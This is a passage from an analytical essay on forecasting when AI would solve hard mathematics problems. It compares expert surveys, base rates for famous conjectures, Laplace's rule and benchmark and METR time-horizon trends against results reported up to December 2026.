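Two of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were about mathematics. One was to "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", with a median forecast of 33.8 years. The other was to prove theorems good enough for today's leading mathematics journals, "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with those theorems as well, with a median of 43.4 years. These were the two longest medians for any of the tasks. Both came from small groups, 45 people for the Putnam task and 31 for the theorems.

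The 2023 survey repeated both mathematics tasks and added a third, with about 250 people answering each task. The new task was to solve a long-standing open problem unaided, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median forecast was 27 years for this task, which gives the 2050 date, and 22 years for publishable theorems. The two latest forecasts were again for mathematics, this time out of 39 tasks. Respondents now expected AI to succeed at the Putnam much sooner, and it was no longer among the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years.

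| Milestone | Survey | Median | Median date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 33.8 years | 2050 | AI solved all twelve problems in December 2025, some of them after the time limit |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 43.4 years | 2059 | AI had produced hundreds of research results, mostly on problems that people chose |
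| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2023 | 22 years | 2045 | As above |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem | 2023 | 27 years | 2050 | AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

Two of the milestones arrived about 24 years before their median dates, leaving aside whether each result meets the exact wording. The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to date because it has a condition about generating the theorems, which few of the 2026 results meet. If the 2026 results count anyway, the 2023 median was 19 years too late and the 2016 median was 33 years too late.

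AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw medians for each half of the sample, which show how much probability the 2016 respondents put on such early dates without the need for fitted curves. In the half asked about fixed years, the median chance that AI would match the best Putnam entrants within ten years was 5%, and AI did so in nine and a half. The same respondents' median chance for publishable theorems was also 5% within ten years, rising to 20% within twenty and only 40% within fifty.

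The other half, who received fixed probabilities, put a 10% chance of publishable theorems at 10 years and a 10% chance of the Putnam at 15 years. Read literally, these answers gave AI a better chance of doing original research by 2026 than of doing well in a student contest by then, which presumably nobody believed. Different people answered the two questions, a few dozen in all, and most were probably guessing about the early, unlikely dates.

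The same respondents were sometimes much too early. In 2016 their median forecast for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee was 5.6 years, but no robot could do it by the end of 2022. Their median for high-school history essays good enough for high grades was 9.6 years, but chatbots were writing them by 2023. So the surveys aren't consistently biased towards late dates, and subtracting twenty years from every forecast wouldn't correct them.

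### How the wording moved the dates

The organizers gave some respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years, to find out whether the choice affected the forecasts. Logically it shouldn't, because both sets of answers are points on the same distribution of arrival dates.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years. For those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. The raw answers from 2016 were also inconsistent. The median respondent answered 40 years when asked when the chance would reach 50%, but 30% when asked for the chance within 40 years.

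Nobody knows why the two versions of the question get different answers. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% may encourage people to imagine that the milestone is certain and only its date is in doubt, whereas asking about the next ten years makes it easy to write down a small number. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts either, so the organizers weight them equally. Their single date is therefore a compromise between two groups who, in effect, disagreed by a factor of two. The mathematics questions were affected too. In 2016, respondents gave the Putnam milestone even odds at 35 years in one version and 50 years in the other.

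The second effect, from asking about occupations instead of tasks, is larger. Most respondents in 2023 were asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their median date was 2047. Others were asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median date was 2116.

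An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or slightly earlier, but it was 69 years later. The gap also appeared in 2016 (2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164), so it isn't the result of one unusual sample.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without committing to any. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have considered whether society would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only whether the machines could be built. And before the question about all occupations, they had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then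 name a job that would be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate is likely to give a later date for all occupations.

If that last explanation is right, the mathematics medians depend on the organizers' choice to ask about mathematics as a list of tasks. AI Impacts points out that a question about the occupation of "math researcher" should get a later date than one about the task of proving theorems, since the job includes more than the task. None of the surveys asked about the occupation, but going by the gap between tasks and occupations elsewhere in the survey, the answer might well have been decades later.

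### Why did mathematics come last?

Survey respondents gave late dates for mathematics even though they expected AI to do many other tasks soon. In 2016 they thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, and in 2023 they thought the same of nearly all 39 tasks.

One explanation is that the 2016 respondents ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Most adults can fold a shirt and almost none can win the Putnam, and the respondents expected machines to fold a shirt 28 years earlier. Robotics researchers have known since the 1980s that how hard a task is for people is a bad guide to how hard it is for machines. Hans Moravec, whose own predictions are in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, observed that it is easier to get machines to do adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The respondents worked in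 machine learning and many must have heard this, but their answers show little sign of it.

By 2023 the pattern had shifted from mathematics towards research in general. After the two mathematics tasks, the next longest forecast was 19 years, for carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a publishable paper about it. The jobs that respondents named as among the last machines could take over fell most often in the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the life, physical and social sciences with 77. This official category for American jobs covers programmers and statisticians as well as mathematicians, so the 91 answers don't show how many people had mathematicians in mind.

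It is also the category that includes the respondents' own work. They may have rated that work as hard to automate because they knew its difficulties firsthand, or because it is flattering to think so. Either reason would lead people to underestimate the difficulty of other people's jobs. The 2016 answers are consistent with this. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the median estimate of the chance of automation within 20 years was 60% for retail sales and 1% for AI research. Asking surgeons and shop managers the same question would be a good test.

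Respondents gave similar dates for original mathematics and complete human-level intelligence, but they do not seem to have simply assumed that the first requires the second. In 2016 the median dates were 2059 for publishable theorems and 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task. In 2023 they were 2045 and 2047. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the date for outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. If the theorem date had been tied to it, it should have moved about as far. Grace and colleagues tested this on respondents who received fixed probabilities, and found that the typical date for theorems had moved about a month later. The margin of error was a little over seven years each way, which is wide but still excludes a 13-year shift. The same respondents, who had seen a machine write fluent prose, moved their dates for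 AI writing a bestseller six years earlier.

The survey respondents seem to have extrapolated from what AI could visibly do on each task, and in October 2023 chatbots still made mistakes in school algebra. For the famous problems, respondents had little other evidence. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 164 years, and anyone who thought of a proof as a single brilliant idea had no way to predict when a machine would have one. Armstrong and Sotala make this point about insight. But that uncertainty is a reason for a very wide distribution, which should put a fair amount of probability on early dates as well as late ones.

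AI also eventually solved these problems with more trial and error than their example suggests. Thousands of agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once, and Claude's August result about the zeta function came after hundreds of failed ideas. A respondent picturing one artificial mathematician waiting for inspiration would not have thought of making so many attempts. That approach works better in mathematics than in most sciences because checking a proof is far easier than running an experiment, and a computer can do it without help.

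Respondents who knew about proof checkers could have anticipated this by analogy with Go. In March 2016, two months before the first survey opened, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, having improved by playing millions of games against itself. It could learn that way because the rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker determines just as firmly whether a proof is valid. But Mathlib did not yet exist, few machine-learning researchers had ever used a proof checker, and the 31 people who gave dates for the theorem question had three other tasks to get through in a survey that took twelve minutes.

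## Base rates: how often famous problems are solved

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey did not have to explain their dates, so their forecasts are harder to inspect than a base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. Calculating a base rate takes a few lines of arithmetic, but deciding what to count is much harder. For a famous mathematical problem, choices that all look reasonable at first give chances of a solution by 2050 from 7% to 94%.

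### The Millennium problems since 2000

The seven Millennium problems are a convenient reference class because they were listed before anyone knew which would be solved. Six of them stayed open for all 24 years from the start of 2000 to the end of 2023, which makes 144 problem-years. Perelman proved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture, after about three years, which brings the total to about 147. One solution in 147 problem-years is a rate of about 0.7% a year for each problem. With six problems left, the chance that somebody solves one of them in a given year is about 4%.

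Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2050, six open problems would accumulate another 162 problem-years. At one solution per 147 problem-years, the expected number of solutions is 162/147, or 1.10. If solutions arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of no solutions when *x* are expected is e^(−*x*), where e is about 2.718. With *x* at 1.10, that chance is 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one solution by 2050.

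A three-year period contains only 18 problem-years, with 0.12 expected solutions. By the same formula, the chance of at least one solution is 11.5%, and the chance of two or more is under 1%.

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were both solved within those three years. The rate of solutions would have had to be about 14 times higher for two in three years to have had a 50% chance.

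The estimated rate rests entirely on Perelman's solution, which was one reason for caution even in advance. With one solution in 147 problem-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from a fortieth of the estimate to 5.6 times the estimate. The chance of a solution by 2050 is 3% at the low end and over 99% at the high end. Even at the high end, the chance of two solutions within three years is only 15%.

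Another difference is that the base rate covers a solution by anyone, while the survey was about a machine working alone. At the base rate, the chance of a solution passes 50% at the end of 2040, ten years before the survey's date, so a forecaster in 2023 could have accepted both estimates and concluded that people would probably find a solution first.

### How long conjectures stay open

A longer list of problems gives a steadier rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The list includes when mathematicians posed each conjecture and, in some cases, when they resolved it.

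Leaving out conjectures that are still open would make mathematics look too quick, because the slowest cases would be missing. AI Impacts kept them in by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. A conjecture posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts as having stayed open for 30 years, then drops out of the calculation. At each age, the method takes the conjectures known to have stayed open that long and finds the share that mathematicians did not resolve at that age. Multiplying these shares together, age by age, gives a curve for the fraction still open after any number of years.

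The curve closely follows a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open after that time. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, close to the 0.7% from the Millennium problems.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) had earlier found that a conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year, an average wait of a century. They used 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been resolved by January 2012. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples, because both samples came from Wikipedia and must overlap heavily.

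Both samples also contain only conjectures that people remember. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate too high, and that hard conjectures may become famous for being hard, which would make it too low. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades. Conjectures proved within a month rarely get names. The rate is therefore a fair guide to problems like the Riemann hypothesis but probably much too low for open problems in general.

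Hisano and Sornette were responding to a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*, where Arbesman and Courtland gave even odds that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. That estimate used 18 problems, all solved, so it had the bias that the Kaplan–Meier method avoids. Hisano and Sornette included open problems and got 41%.

Their figure seems to contain a different mistake. They write that they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a flat 1% a year also gives a 41% chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%. P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024, which is only mild evidence for the lower figure because a 41% chance of a solution also made that outcome more likely than not.

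### Laplace's rule of succession

If Perelman had not proved the Poincaré conjecture, the Millennium problems would have had no solutions in 168 problem-years. The estimated rate would then be zero, but 24 years without a solution would not show that one is impossible. Machines had a similar record at the end of 2023, when none had solved a famous open problem unaided, unless EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture counts.

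Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this case in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each year has the same chance *p* of success, that nobody knows *p*, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all these values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years fail, given that *n* years already have. What remains is the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years:

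*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2023 there had been 67 years without success. Laplace's rule then gives a 28% chance (27/95) of success by the end of 2050 and a 4% chance (3/71) by the end of 2026. The chance reaches 50% after 68 years, in 2091. In general, the rule gives a run of years without success a 50% chance of lasting about as long again.

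The weakness of Laplace's rule is that it assumes every value of *p* is equally likely. Before any attempt, it therefore gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. In 1958, two years after Dartmouth, it would have given a 77% chance of success within ten years, which would have supported the ten-year prediction about an important new theorem that Simon and Newell made that year.

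Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule would have put the tower's chance of collapsing in its first year at one in two. Anyone who knows how long buildings usually stand could make a better estimate.

The answer can also depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts each year as a trial and finds a 48% chance. They have the same evidence, but the first began by assuming a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade, while the second assumed a 50% chance in the first year.

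Sevilla and Erdil fix this by letting the unit of time shrink towards zero. After *T* years without success, the chance of success in the next *t* years becomes *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is 50% for the earthquake. For AI, the change raises the 2050 figure only from 28.4% to 28.7%, because 67 years is a long record. They warn that their version is still too optimistic whenever there is good reason to expect a long wait.

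### Starting from a more realistic first year

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces Laplace's 50% first-year chance of success with one taken from reference classes. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the report's subject, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what a person should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet succeeded.

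If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, the formula in its simplest version becomes

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. A forecaster can also adjust how quickly failures lower the estimate, but this makes little difference within the range Davidson thinks sensible.

The result depends almost entirely on *N*, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. The first was the central ambitions of scientific fields, which have often been achieved. The median time to success in a list of eleven was 75 years, and after allowing for the failures that such a list omits, Davidson put the first-year chance at about 1/300. The second was other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. So few of them seemed likely to arrive within a decade that the chance for any one should be below about 1/100. The third was inventions that transformed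 work and society in the way AGI might. These have been rarer still, which suggests a limit of 1/130. The fourth was mathematical conjectures collected by AI Impacts, which gave 1/170.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. This lowered the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% under Laplace's rule to 4%.

The conjectures had the best data of the four classes, but Davidson rated them the least informative, doubting that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. They look more relevant to a forecast about machines and mathematics because the task is the same, although people solved them, not machines.

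If the first-year chance is 1/300, a machine has a 7% chance of solving a famous problem between 2023 and 2050, and a 0.8% chance of doing so within three years. These estimates are probably too low, since solving one problem is a smaller achievement than matching people at everything. Davidson's most optimistic first-year chance, 1/50, raises them to 19% and 2.5%, respectively.

By the same method, AI researchers' long record of failure should greatly lower the forecasts of people who expected quick success, but change other forecasts only slightly. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance of success from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who began at 1/300 should only have come down to 1/364. A forecaster who thinks the chance is tiny must therefore have some reason other than the long failure, though people often cite that failure to argue that success must be far off.

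### When does the clock start, and what is a trial?

The Millennium problems are much older than the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute dates the oldest, the Riemann hypothesis, to 1859 and the newest, P versus NP, to 1971. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland therefore rejects a rate of one solution in 25 years and puts the problems' average age at about a century. For seven problems, that gives one solution in about 700 problem-years. Using this rate instead lowers the chance of another solution by 2050 from 67% to 21%, and the chance of one within three years from 11.5% to 2.5%.

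Counting from before 2000 biases the estimated solution rate downward. The institute chose its problems in 2000 from among those still open, so a problem solved in 1950 could not have made the list. Including the earlier years therefore increases the denominator with no chance of adding a solution to the numerator.

Calculating a proper base rate for earlier years would require a list of famous problems drawn up at the time. David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems in 1900, but several are too vague for mathematicians to agree on whether anyone has solved them.

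A better argument for the earlier start is that a problem people have failed to solve for a century is probably harder than one they have failed to solve for a decade. AI Impacts' curve offers little support for this, since on that curve an open conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year does not fall as it ages. But there is little data on the oldest problems, so they could be an exception.

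For AI research, the choice of start date is more subjective. Davidson considers 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; and 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success between 2023 and 2050 is 7% if the count starts in 1650 and 53% if it starts in 2000. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same two dates give 4% and 8%. The start date matters less in this case because a forecaster who is sceptical from the outset learns less from the years of failure.

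Counting trials in something other than years can change the answer even more. Suppose each year of work by one AI researcher is a trial, and the total number of researcher-years so far grows by 11% a year, roughly the growth Davidson assumes. The field would then do almost 16 times as much work between 2023 and 2050 as in its whole history before 2023. Under Laplace's rule, this gives a 94% chance of success by 2050 and a 27% chance within three years.

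| Method, starting at the end of 2023 | Who solves the problem | Within three years | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problems, clock from 2000 | Anyone | 11.5% | 67% |
| Millennium problems, clock from when posed | Anyone | 2.5% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule, years since 1956 | A machine | 4% | 28% |
| Laplace's rule, years since 2000 | A machine | 11% | 53% |
| Laplace's rule, researcher-years | A machine | 27% | 94% |
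| First-year chance of 1/300, years since 1956 | A machine | 0.8% | 7% |

The 94% estimate is based on the assumption that the millionth researcher-year is as likely to produce the breakthrough as the first. Davidson thinks that returns diminish, and prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Under that rule, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year. The estimate for AGI by 2036 then rises from 4% to 8% only because AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

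When a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system, the figure was 15%. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion, so many trials would occur within a few years. Much of this depends on how many doublings of computation are equivalent to one doubling of research, which Davidson could estimate only roughly, from progress in image recognition.

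All three counts are defensible, but a forecaster who expected computing power to drive progress had a reason in 2021 to expect AI sooner than they would have based on elapsed time alone.

### When the solver changes

A rate of 0.7% a year reflects the particular people who worked on a problem and the tools they had. Hisano and Sornette stress that the group itself has changed. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year between 1850 and 2000, roughly in step with the world's population, and the number of people trying to prove them presumably grew too.

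If the chance of solving a Millennium problem had also risen by 2% a year after 2023, the figure for 2050 would increase from 67% to 77%. The three-year figure would increase only from 11.5% to 11.8%, so gradual change among human mathematicians can't explain what happened in 2026.

AI became more capable and more widely used within months. Jin and colleagues counted 50 mathematics papers in March 2026 whose authors credited AI with helping to construct a proof, and 445 in the first twenty days of August. Some of this increase came from mathematicians adopting tools that already existed, so it doesn't measure how fast problems were being solved. Still, a base rate from the past century can't reflect a change this large.

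The change was also uneven across fields. In the same collection, authors reported substantive AI help in 11.74% of combinatorics papers but only 2.21% of papers on the analysis of partial differential equations, the field that includes Navier–Stokes. Anyone who used those figures in August to guess which Millennium problem would be solved first would probably have guessed wrong.

As of December 2026, a new base rate can be calculated over two periods, but both have problems. Since 2000 there have been three solutions in about 165 problem-years, or 1.8% a year for each problem. In 2026 alone there were two in fewer than six problem-years, or more than 33% a year. The lower rate mixes two kinds of solver, and the higher one comes from a window chosen because it contained solutions. Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting the first success when it determines where the window begins. If the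 window begins with Navier–Stokes, only the Riemann hypothesis is left to count.

Choosing a base rate raises the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own rate, and the rates don't show which class to use. In 2023, for example, the Riemann hypothesis was a Millennium problem, a conjecture more than 150 years old, a target of AI research and a problem whose solution a computer could check. A forecaster who chose the last class would have found almost no past cases. Usually, the more closely a class fits the event, the less data it contains.

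Base rates are still useful as a check on enthusiasm. In 1958 Simon and Newell thought they had a new kind of solver, and they had a working program as evidence. A first-year chance of 1/300 would have implied about a 3% chance of success within ten years. They would have done well to take that estimate seriously, as would most of the people who made similar announcements over the next half-century.

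A base rate can also make a bold forecast more precise. Anyone who gave even odds at the end of 2023 that a Millennium problem would be solved within three years was predicting a rate nearly six times the rate since 2000. Few people could then have given a convincing reason to expect such an increase, but by the end of July 2026 the unit distance and Jacobian results had provided a good one.

The weakness of this defence is that forecasters can't tell from a base rate alone when it has stopped applying. The same six Millennium problems were open in August 2026 as in 2003. The evidence that something had changed came from AI systems' performance on other, easier problems.

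## Trends: from test scores to dates

Forecasters who extrapolate trends use AI's progress on easier problems to estimate when it will solve hard ones. They choose a measure with several years of data, such as the best score on a benchmark, and fit a curve to it. They then decide which level of the measure represents the milestone, extend the curve, and forecast the year in which it reaches that level.

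Test scores can't rise above 100%, so a straight line is the wrong curve for them. Forecasters often convert each score into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means 4 to 1. If the odds grow by the same factor every year, the score follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top.

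### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 the best language models solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped build the collection, expected it to stay hard for some time and commissioned forecasts of the best score in later years. He was surprised by how high the forecasts were: 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They implied that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double each year.

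Google's Minerva model scored about 50% in June 2022, three years early. The odds of a correct answer had risen more than 13-fold in about a year. Minerva's developers trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. A curve fitted to earlier scores could not have reflected the effect of those changes.

The platform Metaculus resolved a question posted by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, at 94.8%, the best score reached by 1 January 2025. After Minerva, the odds had grown about threefold a year, faster than the commissioned forecasts had predicted but much slower than the 13-fold growth of 2021–22. At that earlier rate, the score would have been above 99.8%.

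### FrontierMath

By late 2024, few benchmarks were still hard for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, then launched FrontierMath, a set of new problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI reported that the models of the time solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, looked at some of the problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later contributed problems recalls that people generally felt machines would not exceed 5%, and that scores reached 10 to 25% within months.

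Epoch then added a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, to the roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems "for decades".

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best models at launch | Under 2% | – | Original |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | – | Original |
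| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | Original, with no limit on computing |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | Revised |

The last score, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, corresponds to missing one problem out of 41. Tao had estimated several years, but it took less than two.

The odds method would have done better than the experts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives GPT-5's 24.8% as the best score in September 2025, or odds of about 1 to 3, up from 1 to 49 ten months earlier. If the odds had kept multiplying at that rate, the score would have reached 50% in January 2026 and 90% in September 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable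 5 reached 87% that summer, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of this accuracy was luck, because a logistic curve can be fitted to any two points.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* were more cautious. In the first half of 2026, they gave a 4% chance that the best score would be 90% or more by the end of the year. The market copies a question from a yearly AI forecasting survey.

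Part of the rise in scores in the summer came from corrections to the benchmark. On 12 June Epoch released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If all these errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

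The errors may also explain why one forecast failed. While GPT-5 was the leading model, Epoch AI pooled the runs of every model it had tested and estimated that all of them together, with unlimited attempts, would solve fewer than 70% of the problems. As a check, it made 132 runs of GPT-5 on each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Some of those problems may have had wrong answers on file, so the failures may partly reflect the errors rather than a limit on what AI could do.

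OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show little sign of one. It solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had withheld, whereas leaked answers would have made it do better on the problems OpenAI could see.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, and have a model attempt each task several times. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and report the length at which that chance is 50%. METR calls this length the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons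 of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The measure reflects how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that this task length had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The first rate means growth of about 3.6-fold a year and the second about sevenfold.

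That month, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the trend to predict the longest task length at the end of 2026. The leading model could complete tasks of about five hours, and the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth seemed to have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

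Nobody knows how many hours of work it would take to solve a famous problem, but a forecaster can try several guesses. The dates below start from a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and count a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Assumed length of the task | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person-year | 2030 | 2028 |
| 100 person-years | 2033 | 2031 |
| 10,000 person-years | 2037 | 2033 |

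Making the problem ten thousand times longer delays the predicted date by only five to seven years. On a fast exponential trend, even a very bad guess about difficulty causes only a limited error in the date. All six predicted dates are well before the survey's 2050, and all are later than the actual date.

There are good reasons not to take the table literally. METR's tasks involve software, and its other studies found similar growth in other fields but from very different starting levels. Its definition of length also excludes work that people could split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. Mathematicians have spent many thousands of person-years on the Riemann hypothesis, but mostly in separate attempts, so it isn't clear whether its length should be the total or the time one person would need with the right idea. METR (2026) also warns that reasonable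 people could get quite different answers when extending the trend to tasks lasting months, partly because most work of that length involves collaboration and none of its test tasks do.

Measurement got harder as the models improved, because placing a model on the scale requires tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 few were left. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the figure "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, the estimated task lengths of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

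The estimated growth rate has proved less sensitive to error than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

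Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes much more. Some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked on the chart.

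It is also unclear which growth rate to extend. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable fraction of the computing budget. In November, after adding much longer tasks, METR still found exponential growth in some abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

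### How the error grows with the horizon

Extrapolation has a long record outside AI, so there is evidence about how large its errors tend to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with the actual costs.

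Their model works with *y*, the logarithm of the cost, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year *y* changes by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* years and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/*m*.

The τ term comes from the shocks. A technology keeps the gain from an unusually good year, so the shocks accumulate, and each extra year adds the same amount to the squared error. The τ²/*m* term comes from a small error in the estimated slope of the trend. That error is multiplied by the number of years ahead, which becomes τ² after squaring, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

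With five years of data, the formula gives 2 + 4/5 = 2.8 for a forecast two years ahead and 25 + 625/5 = 150 for one 25 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, about 1.7 and 12.2, so it is about seven times larger at 25 years than at two. With twenty years of data, the typical error at 25 years falls to 7.5. It would still be 5 if the trend were known perfectly, because future shocks would remain.

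These errors matter less when the forecast is of a date. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, and a typical shock was about 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. With five years of data, a forecast of the cost 25 years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 19. At 40% a year, the cost falls by that factor in about six years, so a forecast of when transistors would reach a given price would typically be wrong by about six years.

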